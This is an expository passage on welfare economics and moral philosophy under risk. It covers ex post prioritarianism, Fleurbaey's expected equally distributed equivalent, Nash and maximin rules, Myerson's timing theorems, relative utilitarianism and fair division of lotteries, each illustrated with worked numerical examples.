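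Ann's utility scale already reflects her attitude to gambles, so a higher expected utility means she would take this one. The rule adds more caution, although no inequality can arise when only one person is affected. The objection assumes that f applies to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, calls this the "Technical" form of the view and distinguishes it from a "Primitivist" form, in which f applies to a quantity of well-being measurable without reference to gambles. A primitivist could avoid the violation if people's own caution followed exactly the same curve f, but the rule would then be the same as Harsanyi's sum of utilities.

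The philosopher Toby Ord found a case that looks worse, which Alexandrie sets out with two people. One option gives both of them 4 or both of them 100, with equal probability. The other gives one person 36 and the other 49 for certain. The gamble has a higher expected value for both, at 52 each, and always produces equality. Ex post prioritarianism with the square root still picks the certain option, because its square roots sum to 13, while the gamble's expected sum is 12. The legal scholar Matthew Adler and the philosopher Nils Holtug have replied that prioritarians attach no value to equality as such, so this case should not trouble them more than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. Alexandrie answers that a utilitarian could use the same reply to dismiss the complaint that utilitarianism ranks giving one person slightly more than 2 and another nothing above giving each of them 1.

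Applying f to people's expected utilities removes the violation of the ex ante Pareto principle in single choices. But Gustafsson shows that the violation returns over a series of choices, which is a problem of dynamic consistency.

### The expected equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey keeps the concern for the worse off and removes the extra caution. For each state, one first finds the utility level that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Economists call this the equally distributed equivalent. With the square root, it is the square of the average square root, so for 36 and 49 it is 6.5 squared, or 42.25. This is slightly below the average utility of 42.5, and the gap is the cost of the inequality. One then averages these levels over the states. In symbols, the rule ranks options by

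E[f⁻¹((f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ))/n)],

where f⁻¹ undoes f. The step that undoes f is the only important difference from ex post prioritarianism, but it changes several verdicts:

| Option | Sum of expected utilities | Ex post prioritarian score | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone: 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann alone: 1.6 or 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| 36 and 49 for certain | 85 | 13 | 42.25 |
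| Both 4 or both 100 | 104 | 12 | 52 |
| Toss for one kidney | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Two kidneys, both sound or both useless | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When only Ann is affected, f⁻¹ cancels f and leaves her expected utility. The same happens whenever everyone has the same utility in each state. If the overall distribution is certain and the only risk is about who will be in which position, the rule agrees with ex post prioritarianism.

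Fleurbaey proves that a continuous rule must have this general form if it satisfies three conditions. The first is statewise dominance. The second is that, when there is no risk, an option that is better for everyone is better. The third is ex ante Pareto, limited to prospects in which everyone shares the same fate in every state. The proof replaces the distribution in each state with its equally distributed equivalent, which by statewise dominance leaves the option's value unchanged. Within each state, everyone now has the same utility, so the limited Pareto condition ranks options by the expected value of that shared utility. Fleurbaey does not have to assume that society obeys the expected-utility axioms, because the averaging over states comes from individuals. The plain sum also has this form, with average utility as the equivalent.

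Fleurbaey's rule is sensitive to correlation between people's risks. If a hazard gives each of two people a one-half chance of dying, with utility 1 for survival and 0 for death, the prospect scores 0.25 when the hazard is certain to kill exactly one of them, 0.375 when the two risks are independent, and 0.5 when either both die or neither does. The expected number of deaths is one in each case, and both the plain sum and ex post prioritarianism treat the three cases alike. Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a hazard sure to kill someone is the least acceptable. He concedes that preferring the hazard that may kill everybody to independent risks is less intuitive, which he again attributes to catastrophe avoidance.

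Fair chances do not raise an option's score under the rule. Fleurbaey assumes that utilities describe an outcome completely, including any benefit of having had a chance, so giving Ann the kidney and tossing a coin for it both score 0.25. The rule also does not fully satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle. It ranks a guaranteed utility of 0.3 for each patient above the coin toss, although the toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5.

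### Risks that only some people bear

Suppose that Ann and Bob each have a utility of 2 for certain, and that Ann can exchange hers for an even chance of 5 or 0. If she were alone, the gamble would be better under Fleurbaey's rule, since its expected utility is 2.5. With Bob present, the gamble scores 1.92, which is less than 2, so it is worse under the rule even though Bob has 2 either way. Fleurbaey notes that in real life the people who face no risk are the dead. His rule could therefore make today's choices depend on how well past generations lived.

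He offers a partial defence, arguing that it is not absurd to worry about leaving future people worse off than their ancestors, and that many sustainability principles reflect the same worry. Some versions of the rule conflict with ex ante Pareto only when that could happen. The ex post generalized Gini rules sort people from worst off to best off in each state, average the utility at each rank over the states and give the lower ranks more weight. With weights of ⅔ and ⅓, Ann's gamble scores 1.83, which is still worse than both having 2 for certain. If Bob had 6 instead, Ann would stay below him whatever happened, and her gamble would be acceptable under the rule. These rules satisfy ex ante Pareto as long as neither option could change who is ahead of whom.

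Fleurbaey also shows how little it takes to rule out any concern for equality. Suppose we require that, if some people share a risk and nobody else faces any, an option that raises the expected utility of everyone in that group is better. Compare three options:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ann gambles alone | (4.05, 2) | (0.05, 2) | (2.05, 2) |
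| Both share a gamble | (2.95, 2.95) | (0.95, 0.95) | (1.95, 1.95) |

Ann's gamble is better than no risk because it raises her expected utility and leaves Bob's unchanged. No risk is better than the shared gamble, which lowers expected utility for both. So Ann's gamble is better than the shared one. But the sum of square roots is higher for the shared gamble in each state, by 3.44 to 3.43 on heads and 1.95 to 1.64 on tails, so statewise dominance implies that the shared gamble is at least as good as Ann's. Any rule with some aversion to inequality leads to the same contradiction if the 0.05 is replaced by a small enough number.

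This reasoning leads to Fleurbaey's variant of Harsanyi's theorem, which says that a rule satisfying statewise dominance and the requirement about groups that share a risk must rank options by a weighted sum of expected utilities. Fleurbaey assumes much less than Harsanyi did and reaches almost the same conclusion. He calls this "a quite serious challenge" to his own approach.

Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, think that a comparison of two options should not depend on the utilities of people who fare the same under both in every state. This is their axiom of independence of the unconcerned. They argue that a discovery that Cleopatra had a miserable life, for example, should not influence public policy today. They combine the axiom with expected utility for society, continuity and two conditions for riskless choices: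 Strong Pareto, and a principle that moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them. The rules that satisfy all five are exactly the ex post prioritarian ones.

They also prove that independence of the unconcerned conflicts with two other attractive conditions. The first is that gambles in which everyone gets the same result as everyone else are equally good if they give everyone the same expected utility. The second is that dividing each state's total equally improves an unequal prospect. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara each win 1 if a fair coin lands the way they bet, and all bet on heads. If Ann switches to tails, the results become unequal. Dividing the winnings equally would then give everyone ⅔ on heads and ⅓ on tails. That is better than the unequal prospect but only as good as everyone betting on heads, so Ann's switch made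 things worse. For the same reason, Bob's switch would make things worse if he alone switched. Independence of the unconcerned implies that it also makes things worse after Ann has switched, and that Cara's switch does too after Ann and Bob have switched. Everyone betting on tails is therefore worse than everyone betting on heads. But both prospects give everyone the same even chance of 1, so by the first condition they are equally good.

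Each rule violates one of the three conditions. The plain sum gives no value to equal division, ex post prioritarianism violates the condition on shared gambles, and Fleurbaey's rule violates independence of the unconcerned. Adler and colleagues add that Fleurbaey's rule respects people's prospects less than it seems to. Swapping Bob's results between two equally likely states changes the score without changing anyone's chances, as in the kidney example.

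They also extend sufficientarianism to risk. This view gives absolute priority to gains for people who have less than enough, meaning those below a threshold, over gains above it. The ex post version compares the expected shortfalls below the threshold, after applying a function like f, and considers what happens above it only to break ties. Suppose the threshold is 10, and everyone can have either 10 for certain or a shared gamble with a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 9. The gamble gives each person an expected utility of 99.09, but the rule ranks it below the certain 10, however small the chance of 9. Such a rule cannot satisfy expected utility for society if gains above the threshold count at all, because no single numerical scale can express absolute priority. Adler and colleagues show that a version that ignores everything above the threshold does satisfy it, but that version counts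 no improvement when people who already have enough become better off.

### Should a shared preference decide?

Alexandrie lists Greaves, Broome and Gustafsson among those who treat a violation of ex ante Pareto as a strong objection. Those willing to accept a violation include the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, Adler and Holtug, and Fleurbaey. The case for the principle is that, if higher expected utility makes an option better for a person, the principle says only that an option that is better for everyone is better overall. A hospital that violated it could not say for whose sake it did so, since the other option was better for each patient given what the hospital knew.

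Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reply with a case in which someone is certain to lose but nobody knows who. Two children, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them both with one of two medicines. The first leaves both with considerably impaired vision (a utility of 0.8). The second leaves one child with excellent vision (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65). Each child is equally likely to get the better result, so the second medicine gives each an expected utility of 0.825.

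Ex ante Pareto favours the second medicine. If each child had a guardian who knew only the odds, both guardians would ask for it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that the guardians agree only because they don't know how the medicine will turn out. If they knew, the unlucky child's guardian would object. Teresa cannot tell which guardian that would be, but as an egalitarian, she thinks 0.8 for each child is better than 1 for one and 0.65 for the other, whichever child has the 1. With full information, she would therefore choose the first medicine in either case. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, on the principle that if we know we would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, we should rank them that way already. This principle is in effect statewise dominance expressed in terms of information.

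They support the argument with a variant in which the second medicine is certain to favour Adam. Teresa knows this but the guardians don't, so each guardian still sees an even gamble and asks for that medicine. Teresa could hardly justify choosing it to Bill by citing his guardian's consent. If she did not know who would benefit but could easily find out, she ought to find out before relying on that consent.

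A defender of ex ante Pareto can answer that in the variant, Teresa knows that the medicine is bad for Bill. In the original case, nobody knows this about either child, and refusing the second medicine gives both of them worse prospects. The argument also relies on Teresa's view of the riskless choice. A utilitarian would reject that view, preferring a total of 1.65 to one of 1.6, and so would someone who adds up square roots. Supporting it requires a sharper curve such as −1/u, under which 1 and 0.65 are together as good as 0.788 for each child.

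Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve therefore show only that someone who would give up some total utility for equality when the results are certain must do the same when only the identity of the loser is unknown, not that equality matters. Their argument seems right for such a person. If Teresa made that trade only when the results were certain, she would choose a medicine knowing that, by her own standards, its result will be worse than the alternative's whichever child it favours. She would be in the same position as the hospital that accepted a delay to toss a coin.

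The disagreement may be partly about what the principle means. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle's usual definition is incomplete, because a person's expected utility can depend on how we pick that person out. Each child has an expected utility of 0.825 when picked out by name, but "the child who will be unlucky" has 0.65. If an option must be better for everyone under every way of picking people out, ex ante Pareto no longer favours the second medicine. The paper supports this "supervaluationist" reading over one that requires only a single way of picking people out, which would make the principle amount to a version of utilitarianism.

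The full-information argument justifies overruling a shared preference only when the same option would be better in every state. It therefore does not support ex post prioritarianism when Ann alone can have 1 for certain or a gamble on 1.6 and 0.5, because the gamble would be better in one state and worse in the other. For the same reason, it does not support Fleurbaey's rule in rejecting Ann's gamble on 5 or 0 when Bob has a certain 2.

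Public health has similar cases. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the benefits. But screening would have helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who were among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve prefer to argue from the children's case because the children have no choice and Teresa is nobody's agent. In the mammogram case, each woman could still choose to be screened, and the officials or doctors might count as the women's agents.

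### Arguments from dominance

Respect for people's attitudes to risk causes difficulties even without inequality. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, compare people who have the same preferences among riskless options but different attitudes to gambles. Suppose a cautious person's utility is the square root of income and a bold person's is income itself. The cautious person is indifferent between a certain 25 and an even chance of 100 or nothing, while the bold person prefers the gamble. It seems natural that two people with the same certain income are equally well off, whatever they think about gambles. If so, they are equally well off whichever way the gamble turns out, and by statewise dominance they are equally well off when they face it. Since the gamble is as good as 25 for the cautious person, it must also be as good as 25 for the bold person,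 which contradicts the bold person's preference. To avoid the contradiction, one must give up statewise dominance, overrule somebody's attitude to risk, or let that attitude affect how well off a person is even when there is no risk.

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, rely only on preferences about which cautious and bold people agree. One prospect stochastically dominates another for Bob if, for every utility level, it gives him no greater chance of ending up at or below that level, and for some level a smaller chance. An even chance of 9 or 1 dominates an even chance of 7 or 1. They assume that society follows stochastic dominance when it points the same way for everyone affected, and that it obeys statewise dominance. With some technical conditions, at least three people and equally likely states, society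 must then rank options by

E[φ₁(u₁) + … + φₙ(uₙ)],

where each φᵢ is a continuous, increasing function. The result does not assume expected utility for individuals or for society.

This formula includes ex post prioritarianism, since the functions may be concave. It excludes any concern for correlation, and therefore excludes Fleurbaey's rule, except when that rule reduces to the plain average. The main step uses Anteriority. Suppose some change for Ann would be good if Bob were poor but bad if Bob were rich, and a fair coin will decide which he is. Making the change only if Bob is poor is better than never making it, and making it only if he is rich is worse than never making it. But Ann's chances are the same under both plans, and so are Bob's, so by Anteriority the plans are equally good. This contradiction shows that whether a change for Ann is good cannot depend on how Bob is doing.

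Someone who prefers the two kidneys to the toss will reject Anteriority, and Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Their second theorem, for choices that affect who will exist, uses a weaker dominance axiom that applies only to people who are certain to exist. This axiom does not by itself require indifference between the two kidney gambles, although the additive rule they derive is still indifferent. The weaker axiom still excludes some familiar rules. Suppose Ann will exist only if a coin lands heads, and will then have utility 1. Bob can have either 1 on heads and 7 on tails, or 9 on heads and 1 on tails. His second prospect dominates his first, and Ann is unaffected. But a rule that maximises the expected average utility of whoever exists favours the first, because its expected average is 4 and the second's is 3. An egalitarian might also favour the first, because it makes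 Ann and Bob equal if she exists, even though it gives Bob worse prospects.

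## Nash and maximin rules under risk

The Nash rule and the maximin rule are two well-known ways to build fairness into a welfare rule. The mathematician John Nash introduced the first in 1950 as a solution to bargaining. It starts from a fallback point, which is the utility dᵢ that each person would have if they all failed to agree, and selects the option with the largest product of gains over it:

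(u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

If the fallback is 0 for both Ann and Bob, the product of their gains is 4 when they have 2 each and 3 when one has 3 and the other 1. For a given total, the product is highest when the gains are equal. Doubling all of Ann's utilities doubles every product, so the ranking does not depend on the unit we use to measure anyone's utility. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, notes that economists commonly assume the Nash rule when they model wage negotiations or the prices that hospitals and insurers agree on.

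The maximin rule maximises the utility of the worst-off person, min(u₁, …, uₙ). It requires us to compare people's levels of utility, which the Nash rule does not. The philosopher John Rawls derived the maximin principle from a choice behind a "veil of ignorance", where people don't know who they are. Mongin and Pivato point out that Rawls, unlike Harsanyi, rejected equal probabilities, expected utility and the use of probability to represent ignorance.

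Both formulas leave open what to do under risk. As with the sum of square roots, we can apply them to people's expected utilities, or apply them to people's utilities in each possible result and average the values.

### A safe option and a toss

Suppose Ann and Bob can each have a utility of 1 for certain, or they can toss a fair coin for a prize worth 3 to whoever wins it. Each has a fallback utility of 0.

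| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Toss | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) |

The three rules score the options as follows:

| Rule | Safe option | Toss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, in either order | 2 | 3 |
| Product, ex ante | 1 | 2.25 |
| Product, ex post | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum, ex ante | 1 | 1.5 |
| Minimum, ex post | 1 | 0 |

Applied ex post, the Nash and maximin rules both rank the safe option first, because the toss always leaves somebody with nothing. But Ann and Bob each expect a utility of 1.5 from the toss and only 1 from the safe option, so this ranking violates ex ante Pareto.

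Ex ante, both rules rank the toss first. But without risk, both rank (1, 1) above (3, 0) and (0, 3), so by either rule the toss turns out worse than (1, 1) whichever way the coin lands. Like the hospital's choice to accept a delay to toss a coin, the ex ante ranking violates both independence and statewise dominance.

In a similar case from Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981), two people would rather toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) than take (4, 4) for certain. Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, doubts that any true egalitarian would call the result equitable. Much depends on when we consider people's preferences, because neither person wants the safe option before the toss but the loser does afterwards.

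The two versions of maximin can also disagree when people's preferences conflict. Prettenthaler considers a society of two people, here called Ann and Bob, with a 5% risk of disaster. In normal times Ann has 500 and Bob 1,000. A disaster would leave Ann with 1,000 and Bob with 400, unless society has a relief programme that brings both to 500.

| Plan | No disaster | Disaster | Expected utilities | Lowest expected utility | Expected minimum |
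|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | (500, 1,000) | (1,000, 400) | (525, 970) | 525 | 495 |
| Relief | (500, 1,000) | (500, 500) | (500, 975) | 500 | 500 |

Ann has the lower expected utility under both plans, so the ex ante rule ranks the plans by her prospects alone and rejects relief, which would cost her money in a disaster. The ex post rule uses the utility of the worst-off person in each state. In a disaster that person is Bob, so the rule favours relief. People who think of maximin as a rule for helping disaster victims presumably have the ex post version in mind.

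### Product, logarithm and geometric mean

Applying the Nash rule ex post raises a further problem, because the ranking can depend on which formula we use. Without risk, we can maximise the product of people's utilities, the sum of the logarithms of their utilities, or the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product. Each of these numbers rises whenever the others do, so they rank sure outcomes identically. They also agree ex ante, when we apply them to expected utilities. They can disagree ex post because averaging over results depends on how far apart the numbers are as well as on their order.

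Suppose Ann and Bob can either each have 2 for certain or share a gamble that gives both the same result. The fallback is again 0.

| Option | Expected utility of each | Expected product | Expected sum of logarithms | Expected geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 each for certain | 2 | 4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Even chance of 1 each or 2.8 each | 1.9 | 4.42 | 1.03 | 1.9 |
| Even chance of 1 each or 3.5 each | 2.25 | 6.63 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

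The expected product is higher for the first gamble than for the certain 2, although the gamble gives both people a lower expected utility. When two people share the same utility u, the product is u², so a rise from 2 to 2.8 adds more than a fall from 2 to 1 takes away. The effect grows with the number of people, because for n people the product is uⁿ. With ten people, an even chance of 1 each or 2.2 each has an expected product of about 1,329, compared with 1,024 for a certain 2 each. The rule therefore favours the gamble, even though it lowers everyone's expected utility from 2 to 1.6.

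The logarithm errs in the opposite direction, ranking the second gamble below the certain 2 although both people expect more from it. This is the extra caution of ex post prioritarianism, because the expected sum of logarithms is a prioritarian rule with f(u) = log u. Since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, even a one-in-a-million chance of leaving one person with no gain over the fallback makes an option infinitely bad.

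When everyone shares the same fate, the geometric mean equals their common utility, so it avoids both errors. It is the version of the Nash rule in Fleurbaey's family, the expected equally distributed equivalent. But it still ranks the safe option above the toss for a prize of 3, because the toss scores 0 whichever way it lands. Anyone who proposes to "maximise the Nash product" for risky choices therefore has to specify which of these formulas they mean.

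### When people's risks are independent

The expected product agrees with the product of expected utilities in one important case. In *Fair Division of Lotteries*, Igarashi and Oh (2026) study goods whose value nobody knows until after they are divided. They show that if each person's value for each good is statistically independent of all the others, an allocation that maximises the Nash product ex ante also maximises it ex post.

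The reason is a standard fact about averages. For two people with a fallback of 0,

E[u₁u₂] = E[u₁] × E[u₂] + Cov(u₁, u₂),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two tend to do well together and negative if one tends to do well when the other does badly. If their utilities are independent, it is zero. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 3 or 0, so that the product of their expected utilities is 2.25. If they toss separate coins, both win a quarter of the time, and the expected product is a quarter of 9, or 2.25. If one coin decides for both, they win together half the time and the expected product is 4.5. If they toss for a single prize, they never win together and it is 0.

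This result therefore does not help with Diamond's kidney example, where one patient's gain is the other's loss. It also does not extend to the other formulas. With separate coins, for example, the expected minimum is 0.75, while the minimum of the expected utilities is 1.5.

Even when the two orders agree, the result may not look fair. Igarashi and Oh describe two fishers dividing three fishing grounds. Tina wants only tuna, and Sam wants only salmon. Two of the grounds each yield 5 tons of tuna and 5 tons of salmon. The third is unexplored. It has a 1% chance of holding 1,000 tons of tuna and otherwise holds none, and the same is true, independently, of salmon. If Tina gets both known grounds and Sam gets the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons, and the product of their expected catches is 100. If each gets one known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina expects 5 tons and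 Sam expects 15, so the product is 75.

The Nash product favours the first division in either order. But that division leaves Sam with nothing 99% of the time, and the chance that neither fisher prefers the other's catch is only 0.0099, compared with 0.99 under the second division. The expected geometric mean favours the second division by about 5.7 to 1, because a small chance of an enormous catch adds less to it than to the Nash product.

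### Myerson's timing theorems

Myerson asked whether it matters if a group decides before or after some uncertainty resolves. In his framework, a choice problem is a set of feasible lists of utilities, one number for each person. The set is convex, meaning the group can also choose lotteries between its options. A choice function f selects a list f(S) from each problem S.

Suppose the group will face problem S with probability λ and problem T otherwise. If it waits to learn which problem it faces, people's expected utilities are λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T). If it decides now, it can make any plan that specifies one option for S and another for T. The expected utilities of these plans form a new problem, written λS + (1 − λ)T, from which it chooses f(λS + (1 − λ)T). Linearity requires the two to be equal:

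f(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T).

Myerson's first theorem is that a choice function f that satisfies linearity and Pareto optimality must be utilitarian. This means that there are fixed non-negative weights such that f always selects an option with the highest weighted sum of utilities.

Suppose f selects the list x in one problem and y in another. If an even chance decides which problem the group faces, linearity implies that f selects the average of x and y in the combined problem. Because this average is Pareto optimal and the set of options is convex, some list of weights gives it the highest weighted sum in the combined problem. Its weighted sum is the average of the weighted sums of x and y, so under the same weights x and y must each have the highest sum in their own problems. Otherwise, replacing one of them with an option that has a higher sum would raise the sum of the average.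 The same argument works for any finite number of problems, and a limiting argument extends it to infinitely many.

Prettenthaler connects this theorem with Mongin's version of Harsanyi's theorem. If society's ranking satisfies independence and Mongin's other axioms, the choices it leads to are linear, so linearity plays the same role for choices as independence does for rankings.

The theorem shows that linear choice functions are utilitarian, but some utilitarian ones are not linear, because several options can tie for the highest sum. Suppose a rule breaks ties in Ann's favour when there is little to divide and in Bob's favour when there is a lot. It always maximises the sum, but people's expected utilities can still depend on when the group decides. For two people, Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) find in *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* that the linear and weakly Paretian choice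 functions are exactly the utilitarian ones with what they call "egalitarian tie-breaking".

Myerson's second theorem starts from a weaker condition, concavity, which requires only that deciding early is never worse for anyone:

f(λS + (1 − λ)T) ≥ λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T) for each person.

Timing may now make a difference, but in Myerson's words, quoted by Prettenthaler, it "would never be a cause for dispute", because everyone would agree to plan ahead. The theorem adds Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing options the group didn't choose does not change its choice. A choice function that meets all three conditions must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The goal of an egalitarian function is the highest equal level of utility, on some fixed scale for comparing people.

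Egalitarian choice satisfies concavity. If the group can give everyone 4 in one problem and 8 in another, and a fair coin decides which problem it faces, then a plan made before the toss can guarantee everyone an expected utility of at least 6, and sometimes more. For example, suppose the group can choose (1, 1) or (3, 0) on heads, and (1, 1) or (0, 3) on tails. If it waits for the toss, an egalitarian choice gives everyone 1. If it plans ahead to choose (3, 0) on heads and (0, 3) on tails, everyone has an expected utility of 1.5.

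### Why the Nash solution fails

The Nash solution satisfies Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so by Myerson's second theorem it must violate concavity. A small example shows how planning ahead can hurt someone. If a coin lands heads, Ann and Bob each get 1 and have nothing to decide. If it lands tails, they must agree on the probability p that Ann, rather than Bob, gets an indivisible prize worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Bob.

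If they wait until the coin has landed tails, the Nash product is 4p × (1 − p), which is highest when each has an even chance. If they decide before the toss, the product of their expected utilities is

(½ + 2p) × (1 − ½p),

which is highest when p is ⅞.

| Rule | Ann's chance if they wait | Ann's chance if they plan ahead | Expected utilities if they wait | Expected utilities if they plan ahead |
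|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 100% | (2.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| Nash | 50% | 87.5% | (1.5, 0.75) | (2.25, 0.56) |
| Maximin | 20% | 20% | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9) |

Under the Nash rule, Ann wants to decide now and Bob wants to wait. Before the toss, Bob already has an expected utility of ½ from the chance of heads, so giving up most of the prize reduces his expected gain by a smaller proportion. Once the coin has landed tails, the prize is all he can hope for, and the same concession would reduce his gain by a much larger proportion. Because the Nash product depends on proportional changes, what Bob might have received on heads affects what he gets on tails.

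To remove disputes of this kind, Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, looked for a solution under which people always prefer an immediate agreement to waiting for uncertainty to resolve. This is the same idea as concavity. Rosenmüller (2004), in *The Maschler-Perles Solution*, describes theirs as the only superadditive solution that also satisfies the usual requirements about changes of scale. Superadditivity means that nobody loses when people combine two problems into one. Myerson's theorem does not exclude their solution, because the solution violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

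Each short step along the frontier of efficient options for two people gives Ann a little more utility and Bob a little less. The length of the step is the square root of the product of her gain and his loss. The solution is the point halfway along the frontier by this measure. Doubling Ann's utilities multiplies every length by √2, so the halfway point stays the same. In the example above, this solution gives Ann and Bob an even chance of the prize whether they decide before or after the toss, so Bob has no reason to wait.

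In other cases, both people gain by deciding early. Suppose that on heads there is a prize worth 2 to either person, and on tails one worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Bob. If they wait, both the Nash solution and the superadditive one give them an even chance of whichever prize appears, so Ann expects 1.5 and Bob expects 0.75. If they agree in advance that Bob gets the prize on heads and Ann gets it on tails, Ann expects 2 and Bob expects 1. Both solutions select this plan, but the Nash solution can't guarantee in every case that everyone will gain by planning.

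The superadditive approach does not extend easily to larger groups. *Extension of the Perles-Maschler solution to N-person bargaining games* (1994) cites Perles's proof that the axioms are incompatible even for three people, and proposes a generalisation that moves through a series of intermediate agreements. If a planner for a large group wants nobody to lose by early decisions and also accepts independence of irrelevant alternatives, only Myerson's two families remain.

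### Relative utilitarianism

A utilitarian choice function needs weights, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, notes that if we simply add up the numbers that people report, anyone can manipulate the result by rescaling theirs, for example by multiplying them by ten. Relative utilitarianism puts everyone on the same scale before adding. It maximises

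(u₁ − d₁)/(M₁ − d₁) + … + (uₙ − dₙ)/(Mₙ − dₙ),

where Mᵢ is the most that person i can get from an option that leaves nobody below the fallback. Each person's utility now runs from 0 at the fallback to 1 at their best acceptable option, whatever unit they started with.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* compares this rule with two others in an example that we can read as dividing a dollar between Ann and Bob. Ann's utility is her share, and Bob's is his share raised to the power 0.4, so his first few cents add the most to his utility. The third rule, named after the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives both people the same fraction of the highest utility each could get.

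| Rule | Bob's share | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarian | 22 cents | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Nash | 29 cents | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35 cents | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Relative utilitarianism produces the least equal result of the three, because it moves money to Ann as long as she gains more than Bob loses on the common scale. Like any sum of utilities, it also doesn't favor Diamond's coin toss.

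Peitler's central axiom is that any option that is best without lotteries must remain among the best when lotteries become possible. The Nash rule violates this. If the only efficient options are (1, ½) and (½, 1), the rule selects both, each with a product of 0.5. Once a coin toss between them is possible, it selects only the toss, which scores 0.56. With other standard axioms, Peitler's condition leads to relative utilitarianism, which is indifferent between the toss and the two options, and Peitler counts this in its favour. To support a view of fairness that does not require equal results, Peitler quotes the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide "clearly in favor of one party" in over 94.5% of cases. That figure shows that arbitrators seldom split a claim down the middle, but not what they should do when two claims are equally strong.

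Pivato offers two further arguments for relative utilitarianism. In the first, an arbitrator choosing among bargaining solutions is indifferent about which person to favour if one person is to get everything. If the arbitrator's preferences also satisfy a Pareto condition and a strong form of linearity, no solution can be better than relative utilitarianism. In the second, people choose a solution for a long series of future problems without knowing which role they will have in each. For a certain class of random problems, relative utilitarianism gives them the highest expected utility of any solution that does not depend on the units in which each person's utility is measured. This is close to Harsanyi's argument, in which people suppose they have an equal chance of being anyone, and it has the same difficulty, since people who will always have the worse role have no reason to accept it.

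The third route is through timing. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) replaces Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weak form of linearity, keeps his other axioms, and derives relative utilitarianism. The paper concludes that relative utilitarianism, unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, is ex ante efficient when people face a lottery over future bargaining problems.

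This advantage depends on the scale, however, because recalculating each person's best option for every new problem changes the weights, and timing can then matter again. In the earlier example, a coin decides whether there is a prize worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Bob. Suppose tails also allows a compromise worth 1.6 to her and 0.8 to him. After the coin has landed tails, the compromise scores 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, while giving either of them the prize scores 1. Before the toss, Ann's best expected utility is 2.5 and Bob's is 1, so a plan to give Ann the prize scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and a plan to compromise scores 0.52 + 0.9 = 1.42. The rule therefore gives Ann the prize if they decide before the toss, but selects the compromise if they decide after tails.

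Fixing the scale once, over everything that could conceivably be on offer, removes the problem, because the rule then uses the same weights whenever it is applied. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* recommends this for public policy, partly because it keeps successive decisions consistent. For bargaining, it recommends a scale based on the available options. Someone has to decide which options a fixed scale includes, and the choice of scale can drastically change the result. In an example the paper takes from the economist David Pearce, one option gives four children 1,001 toys each and lets a fifth die of a curable illness. The other gives the four children 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If these two options set the scale, each child's better option counts as 1 and the worse one as 0, so letting the child die wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes options in which each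 of the other children would die, an extra toy counts for almost nothing and the cure wins.

### Fair chances with nearly fair results

Research on fair division sets standards that an allocation has to meet rather than ranking every option, so Harsanyi's and Myerson's theorems do not apply directly. A common standard is envy-freeness, under which nobody prefers another person's share to their own. When goods are indivisible, exact envy-freeness is often impossible after the fact, but a lottery can still achieve it ex ante.

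Suppose Ann and Bob have to divide three identical laptops. They could toss a coin for all three, or they could take one each and toss for the third. Both lotteries give each of them an expected 1.5 laptops, so neither envies the other's chances. But if they toss for all three, the loser gets nothing. If they toss only for the third, the winner gets two and the loser gets one, so removing one laptop from the winner's share would end the loser's envy. Economists and computer scientists call such an allocation "envy-free up to one item". A lottery offers the "best of both worlds" if it is exactly fair in chances and every allocation it can produce is nearly fair in this sense.

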